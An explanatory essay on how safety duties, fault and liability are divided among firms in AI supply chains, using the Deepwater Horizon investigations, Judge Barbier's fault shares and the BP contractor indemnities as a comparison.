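# Who is responsible for safety when several firms build and run an AI system: lessons from offshore drilling disasters

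## The firms involved in an oil well and in an AI product

The company whose name is on an AI product usually rents its model from a second company, which often rents its computers from a third. Oil companies have drilled offshore wells in a similar way for decades, hiring one firm to supply the rig, another to pump the cement and others to build the safety equipment. After an accident, investigators and courts have to work out which of these firms should have prevented it and which should pay, and they are starting to have to do the same for AI.

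### The chain behind a hiring tool

A supermarket chain might subscribe to a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The seller may be a small recruitment-software firm that has never trained a model from scratch. Such a firm sends each application to a general-purpose model, which can summarise, sort or write almost any text, and gets a score back. The firms whose work goes into such a product, from the supplier of computing power to the business that serves the user, form its AI deployment chain.

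| Firm | Its part in the hiring tool | What it controls | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Rents out the chips and data centres on which the developer trains and runs the model | The machines, and who may use them | What the model is doing for the supermarket |
| Model developer | Trains the general-purpose model and rents out access to it | Training data, design, updates, terms of use | Which jobs are at stake, and what happens to an applicant with a low score |
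| Fine-tuner | Trains the rented model further, here on old job applications | The added data, and its own tests of the result | What the original model learned from |
| Evaluation contractor | Tests the model's abilities or safety for a fee | Its own tests | Whatever the client keeps back, and later changes to the model |
| Deployer | Sells the tool (the recruitment firm) or uses it (the supermarket) | Instructions to the model, the cut-off score, any human review | How the developer built and tested the model |

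One firm can appear in several rows. The recruitment firm is a deployer, and it also becomes a fine-tuner if it trains the model on its customers' old applications. EU law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer", and a customer that starts as a deployer can become a provider.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) lists algorithmic recruitment among the specialist fields in which firms typically rent infrastructure from a larger provider. Smaller customers sign a standard-form contract and pay for each request, and the provider does little or nothing to check who they are or what they intend. A customer may have built its whole product on the provider's model, but the provider does not depend on any one of these customers. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute,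 warned regulators about the same imbalance, in which the firm that deals with the public may lack the power, access or capability to handle every risk in what it sells.

Real chains can be longer than the one in the table. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows a hiring tool as a chain of four components: a program that turns scanned pages into text, another that extracts the relevant passages, a model that predicts how good the candidate is, and the tool itself. Each could come from a different company.

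### The firms on an offshore well

An offshore well begins with a lease, the right to drill a particular block of seabed. Several companies often share a lease, splitting the costs and the oil. One of them, the operator, designs the well, hires the main contractors and makes the main decisions on behalf of all the lease owners, while its partners mostly see reports and bills. The rig owner provides the drilling vessel and much of its crew for a daily fee. A cementing company designs and pumps the cement that seals the gap between the well's steel lining and the rock. An equipment maker supplies the blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed for shutting the well in an emergency. After the sale, the equipment maker relies largely on the rig owner for information about the valves' condition. Companies in each of these roles were involved in the well that blew out beneath the rig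 Deepwater Horizon in April 2010, killing 11 workers.

The operator has no exact counterpart in AI. The recruitment firm comes closest, since it puts the product together and this chain would not exist without it. But an operator specifies the work it wants and keeps its own staff on the rig while others do it. The recruitment firm takes a finished model on the developer's terms, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that typically no one actor has overall control of such a chain. If a legislature wants one firm to act as the operator of an AI system, it may have to assign that role itself.

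The parts of an AI product are also harder to examine separately than those of an oil well. Cement, pipe and valves remain separate objects, and an investigator who can recover them can test each one. Hopkins and colleagues liken AI components to the ingredients of a soup, because nobody can easily tell which of a fine-tuned model's behaviours came from the original developer and which from the fine-tuner. If the developer updates the original model, a firm further down the supply chain may find its product behaving oddly and have no way to undo the change.

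### Duty, fault and payment

The firm that had a duty to prevent an accident, the firm at fault and the firm that pays may all be different. Suppose a valve on a rig fails and injures a member of the rig owner's crew. The law may have required the operator to keep the well safe, a court may find that a maintenance contractor was careless, and the contracts may require the rig owner to pay.

A safety duty is an obligation to prevent harm rather than to pay for it afterwards. The duty holder is the firm that the law makes responsible for the safety of an installation or system. In some countries, an offshore duty holder must give the regulator a safety case, a written argument that it has the risks under control. Some duties are non-delegable, which means a firm keeps them even when it hires another to do the work. If an employer has a non-delegable duty to provide safe scaffolding and hires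 a contractor to put it up, the employer cannot defend itself after a collapse by blaming the contractor.

A court decides who was at fault and may assign each party a percentage, called its fault share. But under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole loss from any one liable party, which may then claim against the others. Suppose a court assigns 90% of the fault for a $10 million loss to a bankrupt contractor and 10% to a solvent operator. The operator pays the victim the full $10 million and has little hope of recovering the contractor's $9 million share.

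Contracts can then shift the cost again. An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's losses or liabilities. For example, the recruitment firm might promise to cover the model developer's legal costs and damages if a rejected applicant sues the developer. In a knock-for-knock scheme, firms exchange indemnities so that each bears the cost of harm to its own people and property, whoever caused it. If the cementing company's mistake injures a rig owner's employee, the rig owner pays. This saves the firms from suing each other and from insuring the same risk twice, but the firm that made the mistake may pay nothing for it. These agreements ordinarily don't change who has a safety duty under statute.

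The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability to compensate. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take blame to require both causing a harm and acting faultily, but they observe that a party can be made to answer for a harm simply because it has the money to pay. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between preventing a harm, halting it, correcting it and compensating for it, which is the only one of the four that a payment achieves.

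Duty also affects how people judge causes. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) imagines an oil executive whose failures contributed less to a disaster than the actions of the managers and workers on the rig. Thompson argues that if the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, it is still legitimate to cite the executive as one of the most important causes. A firm can also play a small part in causing a disaster and still have seriously breached its duty.

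### The problem of many hands

Decades earlier, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson had named the underlying difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The usual responses blame whoever is at the top or the institution as a whole, and Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He thought it better to ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person could have done otherwise.

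Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. Groups and organisations write most software, often using components written by others. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later revisited three other barriers to accountability from her 1996 essay: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and using terms of service to deny liability for software that the seller still owns. Cobbe and colleagues add that the many hands are now whole organisations, each keeping control of its own part while the others depend on it.

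Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, looks for who is responsible by describing the harm more narrowly. In the Deepwater Horizon spill, Thompson argues, there may be no individual who caused the environmental damage, but we are more likely to find individuals who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. The same approach works for the hiring tool. It isn't obvious who is responsible for the AI discriminating, but somebody decided to sell the tool without checking how it scored older applicants. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, because it would clear everyone involved.

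Thompson concedes that even after everyone at fault has taken a share of the blame, the damage may exceed what those shares add up to. For the remainder, Thompson proposes adding independent overseers whose only job is to watch how the organisation works and get its defects corrected. Thompson also writes mainly about people inside organisations, and objects to holding only the organisation responsible. Safety law and damages claims, however, deal largely with firms, so a firm can be the right defendant even when it is still undecided whether its managers are responsible.

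### The accountability horizon

A firm in a long chain can often claim that it did not know. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see the chain. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but may know nothing of the connections beyond. Its knowledge of the firms it can see is also incomplete. The model developer does not know about the supermarket's vacancies, and the supermarket has no access to the model's training and testing records. A proper risk assessment needs both, so Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no firm in the chain can make one.

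*Position is Power* (2025) describes one example, system prompts, which are standing instructions that a firm places ahead of the user's text. The model developer can add one and the recruitment firm another, and each sees only its own. If the developer's prompt told the model to be encouraging, every applicant's score might rise, and the recruitment firm would see the odd scores but not their cause. Hopkins and colleagues formalise the general point by treating the chain as a graph, with an arrow from each component to whatever is built on it. If a firm knows its suppliers only up to *m* steps back, it cannot see any dealings among suppliers further back. They also show, in theory and by experiment, that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain grows longer or wider, so an applicant who asks why the tool turned her down may get a less accurate answer.

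Disclosure could solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes firms' failure to share information mostly to commercial confidentiality, which a contract or a statute could override. But it also gives two other causes: a firm may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact. Disclosure rules would not reveal either kind of risk in advance. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers check their customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but acknowledge that this would let providers see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

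However, not seeing a problem is a weaker excuse than it seems. Thompson argues that ignorance is an excuse only when it is not itself negligent, and that executives can be responsible for a mistake they did not specifically foresee if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were probable. A model developer can certainly expect somebody to use a general-purpose model to screen job applicants, even though it cannot know about one supermarket's vacancies.

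### What the 2026 mapping study measured

Cobbe and colleagues reasoned from how AI services work and what their contracts contain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) adds some measurements of the links between organisations. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, started from 36 model developers and searched Google month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026, for news, press releases and company blogs about their deals. They used a language model to read more than 13,000 documents and extract every relationship between two organisations. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

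Google had the most ties (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia came first on a measure closer to dependence, with 1,817 organisations one or two steps downstream of it. Most firms can see no further than about two steps. Some firms are also linked in more than one way. Microsoft and OpenAI were linked as investor and investee in all 48 months, and as supplier and customer in 39 of them.

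To measure concentration, the researchers applied the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to established ties between companies. The index is the sum of the squares of each company's share. If *n* companies had equal shares, the index would be 1/*n*, so its reciprocal is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same score.

| Ties counted | Companies | Share of ties belonging to the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
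|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

Ties are thus most concentrated in hardware and models, the two inputs that the recruitment firm has to rent. It is less clear whether concentration is growing. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, and the top tenth's share of ties has trended upwards since a dip in 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies, which is higher when ties are spread more evenly, has also risen.

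These figures count publicly reported ties, and a tie counts again in each month that the documents mention it. They do not measure sales or market share, and the researchers think revenue figures would probably show more concentration. A search that begins with large model developers will also tend to find them at the centre. The individual entries look sound. Of 50 that the team checked by hand, 45 were right in every field, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. Missing entries are a bigger worry, because private contracts are absent and the researchers dropped any organisation that appeared in fewer than three records. A small recruitment firm with a single rented model would probably not be on the map.

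## Deepwater Horizon: what each firm did and what investigators found

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas from a well called Macondo reached the deck of the Deepwater Horizon, about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until BP capped the well on 15 July.

The companies at Macondo worked side by side on one rig, and several of them watched the same readings, whereas a firm in an AI deployment chain often cannot see what its suppliers and customers are doing. Even on the rig, some warnings never reached the people who could have stopped the work, and others reached them but made no difference. The fullest account of how this happened is *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), which Judge Carl Barbier of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana wrote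 after trying the case without a jury.

### The companies and the well

BP leased the block of seabed from the US government in 2008 and was the well's operator. Anadarko and MOEX shared the lease but took no part in the trial over fault. Transocean owned the rig and employed its crew, including the drillers, who had to watch the well and shut it if oil or gas began to enter. Halliburton tested and pumped the cement, and its Sperry division supplied mudloggers, technicians who monitored the well's readings as a backup to the drillers. Cameron made the blowout preventer, and M-I supplied the drilling fluids. BP's senior people on the rig were its well site leaders, who gave the crew instructions and could consult engineers in Houston.

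Oil and gas deep underground are at high pressure. A drilling crew holds them back with mud, a dense fluid whose weight presses outwards on the rock. If the mud is too light, oil and gas push into the well. Drillers call this a kick, and an unchecked kick can become a blowout. If the mud is too heavy, the rock cracks and the mud drains away.

At Macondo the margin between drilling mud that was too light and mud that was too heavy was narrow, and it shrank with depth. On 4 April all the mud the crew pumped down was lost into the rock. BP repaired the formation and then, on 9 April, decided to drill another 100 feet with almost no margin left. By then BP was 54 days behind schedule and $60 million over budget, and each extra day cost it about $1 million more. An expert witness for the government called the decision to keep drilling one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years. Barbier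 agreed that it was dangerous and found that BP did it for profit. He counted it as the first link in the chain of causes because it left the bottom of the well fragile and full of debris.

BP now wanted to seal the well and leave, so that another rig could come later and bring it into production. The crew was to cement the bottom of the well, test the seal, replace the mud in the upper part with seawater, and set a second cement plug higher up. The well blew out while they were replacing the mud.

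### The cement tests

BP asked Jesse Gagliano of Halliburton to recommend a cement. Gagliano proposed foamed cement, which has nitrogen bubbles injected into it on the way down the well. The bubbles make the cement lighter, so it is less likely to crack fragile rock, but they have to stay evenly spread until the cement sets. If the foam is unstable, the nitrogen breaks out and the cement may not seal.

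Halliburton also suggested using cement left on the rig from BP's previous well, which saved BP from paying to dispose of it and buy a new batch. But the blend contained a defoamer, an additive that gets rid of bubbles, and Halliburton's internal procedures advised against foaming cement that contained it. Gagliano had warned two BP engineers about the same additive in December 2009, when the leftover cement was on another rig. This time he added a surfactant, which can cancel out a defoamer if there is enough of it, but only laboratory tests could show whether there was enough.

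In October 2010 Fred Bartlit, chief counsel to President Obama's national commission on the disaster, made the test history public. Bartlit said that Halliburton had given BP some of the data only after the blowout, and that BP might have gone ahead without any result indicating that the foam would be stable. Halliburton disputed this in a statement that the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported. According to Halliburton, its February tests used a different mixture, its laboratory put the wrong amount of cement blend into the first April test, and BP knew about that mistake. Halliburton also said that a second April test had shown the agreed mixture to be stable, but that BP then changed the mixture.

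Barbier's findings on the tests favored neither company. Most of the tests indicated the cement was unstable. One suggested it might be stable, but the government's cement expert said he would have tested further because the cement had come out denser than intended. BP received only one result before the blowout, and it indicated instability or, at best, was inconclusive.

BP did change the recipe, as Halliburton said. To protect the rock, BP wanted to pump slowly, so the cement had to stay liquid for longer. On 18 April, the day before the job, BP told Halliburton to raise the dose of retarder, the additive that delays setting, from 8 to 9 gallons per 100 sacks of cement. Retarder can also destabilise foamed cement. Brian Morel, a BP engineer, had written on 17 April that he preferred the higher dose even with "the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen". BP had no test results for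 the new recipe when pumping began.

Halliburton was responsible for testing the cement and recommending a design, which BP then had to judge good enough or not. Under their contract, BP received Halliburton's recommendations "as opinions only". BP's internal guidance said that relying on a service company's expertise was unacceptable, and BP's own cement specialist reviewed the design, so in principle two companies were checking the same cement. Halliburton was slow with the tests, did not disclose all the results and never voiced concern about them. BP had asked for the results and complained internally that Halliburton's Gagliano "waited until the last minute", but went ahead anyway. Judge Barbier held both companies to blame for the unstable cement and added that Halliburton's conduct did not excuse BP's.

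Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well in the Timor Sea, which blew out in August 2009 after its cement seal failed. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, recounts that an Australian inquiry into that blowout declined to criticise Halliburton. The operator had controlled the cementing, and nobody had required or expected Halliburton to do more than follow instructions. If a contractor need only follow instructions, the operator loses much of the benefit of hiring a specialist.

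### Where the cement went

Barbier nevertheless concluded that the unstable cement did not cause the blowout. Before pumping the cement, the crew had to force open a fitting near the bottom of the steel lining so that its valves would let fluid through in only one direction. On the ninth and last attempt, the pressure reached 3,142 pounds per square inch (psi) and then suddenly dropped. "Yah, we blew it," Morel wrote, "but still not sure what we blew yet."

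Barbier accepted the explanation of Halliburton's expert that the surge had split the lining below the fitting, and that the cement had escaped through the split and never covered the oil-bearing rock beneath it. On this account, even perfect cement would have failed. The commission's earlier *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) concluded that the cement had failed to seal off the oil and gas, but that the exact reason might never be known. It also concluded that a poor cement design was one of the things that had raised the risk.

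BP could have found out where the cement had gone by running a cement bond log, a survey that uses sound waves to check cement behind the lining. A team from another contractor, Schlumberger, was waiting on the rig to run one, which would have taken 10 to 12 hours. On a conference call on the morning of 20 April, BP's John Guide asked whether they should run it. None of the BP, Halliburton and Transocean employees on the call said yes, and BP sent the Schlumberger team home.

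BP's decision tree called for the survey only if fluid went missing during the cement job, and none had. But the lack of fluid loss could not show that the cement was in the right place, and BP's engineers already suspected that the lining might have broken. Barbier found that a prudent operator would have run the survey even if its own decision tree and its contractors indicated that it was unnecessary. He concluded that BP skipped the survey mainly to save time and money, and that skipping it was a substantial cause of the blowout.

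### The negative pressure test

Without the survey, the only check left on the cement was the negative pressure test, which shows whether the seal will hold once the heavy mud is gone. The crew replaces some of the mud with seawater, which lowers the pressure inside the well until the oil and gas in the rock push inwards harder than the fluid in the well pushes back. They release any pressure at the top until the gauge reads zero, and then they wait. The gauge stays at zero if the well is sealed and climbs if something is getting in. The crew can also leave the top of a pipe open and watch for fluid coming out. The experts at the trial agreed that an unclear result counts as a fail.

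The crew could take pressure readings through the drill pipe or through the kill line, a separate pipe running from the rig down to the blowout preventer. Both pipes connected to the same fluid, so the two readings should have matched if the valves were set properly.

The test began at 4:55 p.m. on the drill pipe, the Transocean crew's usual method. By about 5:30 the readings were bad enough that the crew should at least have restarted the test. Instead, BP's well site leader, Don Vidrine, told them to move it to the kill line. Between 6:00 and 6:35 the pressure on the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi, about 95 times normal air pressure, and stayed there. Shortly after 7:00 the crew opened the kill line, and nothing came out for 30 minutes. At 7:55, with the drill pipe still at 1,400 psi, BP's well site leaders declared the test a success, and the Transocean crew agreed.

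The kill line was blocked, and Barbier found that the likely cause was a thick material BP had pumped in to keep the mud and seawater apart. The material was normally used for plugging cracks in rock. M-I had suggested using up the leftover stock this way, but had also warned BP that it might plug small openings. None of the drilling experts at the trial had heard of anyone using the material this way. BP believed it could legally dump the material overboard once it had been through the well, instead of paying to dispose of it on shore.

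### The "bladder effect"

The men on the rig noticed that the two readings disagreed and discussed it at length. They concluded that heavy mud above a closed rubber seal in the blowout preventer was pressing on the seal and squeezing the fluid below, an explanation they later called the bladder effect. Nobody at the trial defended it, and no witness had ever heard of it as a reason to pass a test.

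Who first offered this explanation is disputed. The *Chief Counsel's Report* attributes it to experienced members of the Transocean crew. At the trial, a BP trainee named Lee Lambert testified that Jason Anderson, Transocean's drilling supervisor on duty, offered it first. Notes from BP's interviews with its two well site leaders agree with this. Anderson died in the explosion and could not give his account. But Lambert also testified that he asked Bob Kaluza, one of the well site leaders, whether such a thing was possible, and that Kaluza said it was. Five days after the blowout, Kaluza emailed colleagues a more detailed version that didn't credit Anderson. A BP vice-president replied with more than 500 question marks. Barbier inferred that the theory had more likely come from Kaluza.

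The theory was convenient because it explained away the only reading that kept the test from passing, and it seemed to be supported when nothing flowed from the kill line for half an hour. The chief counsel's team also found that BP had not properly trained or supported its people on the rig. Barbier judged BP's well site leaders more harshly. He agreed with Transocean's expert that the drillers were not engineers and did not have all the facts, while the well site leaders had a technical staff in Houston. In his view, the well site leaders should have known not to accept the theory, even if Anderson had proposed it.

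Transocean's crew could have stopped the work, and BP had no power to make them continue. But their senior supervisor, Randy Ezell, said "it was BP's well", and BP's man had the final say on the test. Stop-work authority also depends on whether people feel free to use it. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, 46% of crew members surveyed on the rig that March thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. There is no evidence that such fear silenced anyone on 20 April, and the drillers appear to have believed the explanation.

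### The call to Houston

At 8:52 p.m. Vidrine called Mark Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer in Houston. Neither man testified at the trial, so the record of the call comes from BP investigators' notes of an interview with Hafle that July. Vidrine mentioned pressure on the drill pipe and none on the kill line. Hafle answered that this could not happen in a properly set-up test, and suggested trapped pressure or a wrongly set valve as the cause. Vidrine was satisfied that the test had gone well. Hafle told the investigators that it had been unclear which part of the test Vidrine meant, and that he had assumed Vidrine saw no problem.

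The call lasted about ten minutes. By BP's own estimate, oil and gas began entering the well just as the call started. They did not pass the blowout preventer until about 9:38, 36 minutes after the call ended. An order to repeat the test during that time would have saved the rig, because the crew would first have stopped the pumps and closed the well. Hafle could have checked the live data from the rig on his office computer, but he didn't. There is no evidence that Vidrine told the Transocean crew about the conversation, and at 9:14 he ordered them to carry on pumping.

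BP's investigators left the call out of their published report and wrote that they had found no evidence that anyone on the rig had consulted outsiders about the pressure. Barbier called that statement "patently false" because the investigators had the notes, and he inferred that they had omitted the call to avoid further blame.

### The last hour on the rig

After the test, the drillers were responsible for catching nearly everything that went wrong. The first sign of trouble, a pressure rise of 100 psi over seven minutes just after 9:00, was so slight that Barbier blamed nobody for missing it. From 9:08 to 9:14 the pumps were off, and the pressure rose by 246 psi when it should not have risen at all. Transocean's drillers and Halliburton's mudlogger should have noticed this and investigated.

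The mudlogger soon had less information. When the pumps restarted, the crew sent the returning fluid overboard by a route that bypassed Halliburton's flow sensor. Transocean had its own sensor, but neither the mudlogger nor anyone in Houston could see its data. BP had also allowed other work to continue during the operation, including moving fluids between tanks, which made it harder to compare the fluid going into the well with the fluid coming out.

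By 9:31 the drillers had stopped the pumps to look into another odd reading. All the drilling experts at the trial said the crew should then have checked for flow and shut the well immediately, which they could do without asking BP. Instead, they spent about ten minutes trying to diagnose the problem. By the time they activated the blowout preventer, gas was already above it. They should have sent the flow over the side, but they sent it into a separator built for small amounts of gas. Gas spread across the deck and exploded at 9:49.

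The blowout preventer should then have cut the pipe and sealed the well automatically. It had two control units for this, and either would have been enough. One had a flat battery, which Transocean had not replaced since November 2007, although its policy was to replace it every year. Cameron had sent Transocean a reminder about batteries in February 2010, and a supervisor on the rig had tried to check the charge, but could not because the unit was already on the seabed. The other control unit had a valve with a coil wired backwards. The captain could have disconnected the rig from the well before the explosion, but did not think he had the authority. He was in command in an emergency, but Transocean had told him in a letter that well control operations were not an emergency.

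### How the investigations divided responsibility

Every official investigation treated BP as the company with overall responsibility, but they disagreed about how much of the disaster this explained. The national commission wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* that BP, as operator, was in the best position to promote safety on the rig. It also traced several mistakes directly to Transocean and noted that Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own tests. It concluded that the whole industry had to change, because no oil company drills a well entirely by itself.

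Its *Chief Counsel's Report* blamed the disaster on bad management at all three companies. BP did not supervise its contractors adequately, and they did not give BP the full benefit of their expertise. Halliburton seems to have done little to supervise its key cementing staff. Transocean did not tell the Deepwater Horizon's crew what it had learned from a recent, similar near miss.

The Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator ran the Joint Investigation Team, which published its report in two volumes in 2011. In one, the Coast Guard focused on the rig and criticised Transocean's safety management. In the other, the regulator held BP, as operator, ultimately responsible for safe operations at the well, and found that BP's contractors had also broken some federal rules.

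The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, did not finish its investigation until 2016. It focused more on how an operator and a drilling contractor should divide responsibility for major hazards, and criticised US rules for leaving this unclear. The board disagreed with Barbier about the blowout preventer. It concluded in 2014 that the blades had probably closed on the night of the explosion, but that pressure had already bent the pipe out of their path.

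These investigators could list failures at three companies without ranking them because they were looking for causes and remedies, whereas a judge apportioning liability had to assign each company a percentage of the fault.

### BP's argument and the fault shares

BP argued that an operator is not the only company responsible for safety. Lamar McKay, president of BP America at the time of the blowout, testified that the operator's role meant "shared responsibility", according to Bangor Daily News' *BP accepts role in spill at trial, aims to spread blame* (2013). He also called managing the dangers of deepwater drilling a "team effort" and said that contractors sometimes manage the risk, CBS News' *BP Executive To Resume Oil Spill Testimony* reported. BP's investigation report had similarly described the accident as a series of failures by several companies.

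Much of this was true. Federal rules required contractors as well as operators to keep wells under control. Transocean's contract made it primarily responsible for monitoring the well, and nobody else on the rig was responsible for triggering the blowout preventer. Transocean, like BP, had pleaded guilty to a crime over its part in the test. Barbier agreed that the firms shared responsibility but did not accept that this reduced BP's.

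| Company | Fault share | Grade of fault | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 67% | Reckless | Drilling the last 100 feet; skipping the cement survey; blocking the kill line; misreading the test; allowing other work while the crew replaced the mud |
| Transocean | 30% | Negligent | Misreading the test; shutting the well late; sending gas to the separator; poor upkeep of the blowout preventer; failing to disconnect the rig in time |
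| Halliburton | 3% | Negligent | Missing the pressure rise at 9:08 |

Barbier had dismissed the claims against Cameron and M-I during the trial. The percentages of fault did not determine who would finally pay, because the companies had exchanged indemnities and some had already settled.

Negligence means failing to take the care a sensible person would take in the same circumstances. A company is reckless if it goes ahead despite knowing facts that would show a reasonable person a much greater danger than negligence requires. Vidrine and Hafle knew about the conflicting pressures, and repeating the test would have cost very little compared with a blowout. Barbier found that their handling of the test was reckless by itself. Alternatively, he found that BP's series of lesser failures together amounted to recklessness. Under the Clean Water Act, the federal water pollution law, this was gross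 negligence and wilful misconduct, which raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 per barrel spilled to at least $4,000.

### Why BP's share was so large

Transocean's list of errors is about as long as BP's, and its crew made most of the mistakes in the last hour. But to apportion fault, a judge has to weigh how serious each error was and what part it played, rather than just count them. Barbier noted that BP contributed to most of Transocean's failures. BP had the final say on the test, had moved it from the drill pipe to the kill line, and had chosen the material that blocked the kill line. BP's own drilling expert thought the crew would have read the test correctly if they had been allowed to finish it on the drill pipe. The crew also never heard what Hafle had told Vidrine. And once BP had approved the well as sealed, the drillers had less reason to suspect that a strange reading meant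 gas.

It also mattered that the drillers and the captain had minutes to react to a rapidly worsening situation, whereas BP had made its choices over days. Transocean's failures were mostly failures to stop a danger that BP's had created. Barbier thought the drillers had been attentive even when they were wrong, and he gave Transocean some credit for the evacuation, in which everyone who survived the first explosions apparently got off the rig.

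The reasoning is persuasive about the test but weaker on the blowout preventer, since Transocean had years to change a battery. Some of the percentages depend on technical findings that other investigators did not reach. Barbier called Halliburton's conduct over the cement "egregious", including its destruction of computer simulations after the accident. He gave that conduct no weight in the fault shares because he had decided that the cement went to the wrong place and would have failed anyway. If he had decided that unstable foam let the gas through, as BP argued, Halliburton's share would surely have been higher than 3%. If the Chemical Safety Board is right that the blades closed that night, Transocean's poor maintenance did not stop them from closing, and the case for its 30% share is weaker.

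BP's argument failed most clearly on decisions that were its own to make. BP was responsible for skipping the cement survey even though no contractor had asked for one, and for pumping untested cement even though Halliburton had been slow. It could not blame Transocean's crew for a bad theory that its own men were supposed to reject. In each case, a contractor's silence or mistake could add to the contractor's fault without reducing BP's.

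Barbier was more cautious about blaming BP's management. He thought BP's employees had behaved badly enough to warrant punitive damages, but precedent in his circuit allowed them only if the recklessness came from company policy or from an official who made policy. Vidrine and Hafle did not make policy. He remarked that oil and gas under pressure presumably react the same way whether an executive or a well site leader misreads the test, and found that BP would have been liable for punitive damages under the rules in two other federal circuits. He also found no proof that BP's system for preventing major accidents was defective or had caused the blowout. The national commission, which also considered BP's earlier accidents in Scotland, Texas and Alaska, had concluded that BP's safety lapses were "chronic".

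## Deepwater Horizon and Piper Alpha: how contracts moved the bill

Contracts and federal law, rather than Judge Barbier's fault shares, decided who paid for the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP had promised in its contracts to pay for oil that escaped from the well, even if a contractor's carelessness caused the leak. Federal law also made the well's owners liable without proof of fault. After Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded in July 1988, indemnities instead required the contractors to pay the operator.

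### What the contracts promised

Predecessors of BP and Transocean signed the drilling contract in 1998, before the rig existed. BP's contract with Halliburton dated from April 2009. Both contracts divided losses mainly by where they arose and who suffered them, rather than by who caused them.

| Loss | BP–Transocean contract | BP–Halliburton contract |
|---|---|---|
| Oil escaping from the well under water | BP | BP |
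| Pollution from the contractor's own fluids or equipment, on or above the surface | Transocean | Halliburton |
| Death or injury of the contractor's staff | Transocean | Halliburton |
| Loss of the contractor's equipment | Transocean, including the rig | Halliburton |
| Damage to the well itself | BP | BP |

The drilling contract made a small exception for damage to the well. If Transocean's negligence ruined the hole, BP could make it drill a replacement at 80% of the usual rate, so BP would still have paid most of the cost of fixing its contractor's mistake.

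The Macondo oil escaped under water, so both contracts made BP responsible for the pollution costs. The indemnities applied whatever the cause of the loss, and both contracts expressly included gross negligence.

### The January 2012 rulings

Before the trial, BP and Transocean asked Barbier to decide what BP's promise covered. BP accepted that it had to cover pollution claims arising from Transocean's ordinary negligence, but argued that gross negligence was excluded because the pollution clause mentioned only "negligence or fault". Barbier rejected this reading on 26 January, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2012). A separate clause defined every indemnity in the contract as including gross negligence unless the companies had specifically limited it. They had written such limits elsewhere, for instance on damage to the well, but not in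 the pollution clause.

BP also argued that the promise was contrary to public policy, a ground on which courts can refuse to enforce a contract that would harm the public. Barbier's answer depended on the difference between a release and an indemnity. In a release, a firm gives up its right to sue its partner for its own losses. Gross negligence makes a release unenforceable, because otherwise the injured firm would get nothing from the firm that injured it. Under an indemnity, outsiders such as a hotel that has lost business can still sue, and the contract only changes who ends up paying them.

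Barbier had other reasons to enforce the indemnity. BP and Transocean were experienced companies with roughly equal bargaining power. If either was weaker, it was Transocean, which was worth $16 billion in 2011 against BP's $133 billion. Transocean had also accepted large risks of its own, so the contract did not obviously encourage it to be reckless. He therefore held that BP must cover other people's compensation claims over the underwater spill, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent.

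Barbier did not let the contract shift punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act to another firm. Punitive damages are meant to punish a wrongdoer and deter others, and he agreed with an earlier judge that passing them on would "make a mockery of the very concept". Civil penalties have the same main purposes. A judge must also set them according to the violator's culpability, its record and the effect on its finances. If a contract moved the penalty, the guilty firm would escape it and a possibly innocent one would pay an amount set for a different firm. Cleanup costs could be moved because they are meant to repair damage rather than to punish.

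Five days later, Barbier applied the same reasoning to Halliburton in a second *Order and Reasons* (2012). BP also argued that Halliburton had fraudulently concealed information about its cement tests. Barbier agreed that fraud could void an indemnity, because fraud is intentional, but he did not yet decide whether Halliburton had committed it. After the trial, his court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, upheld both contractors' indemnities and releases.

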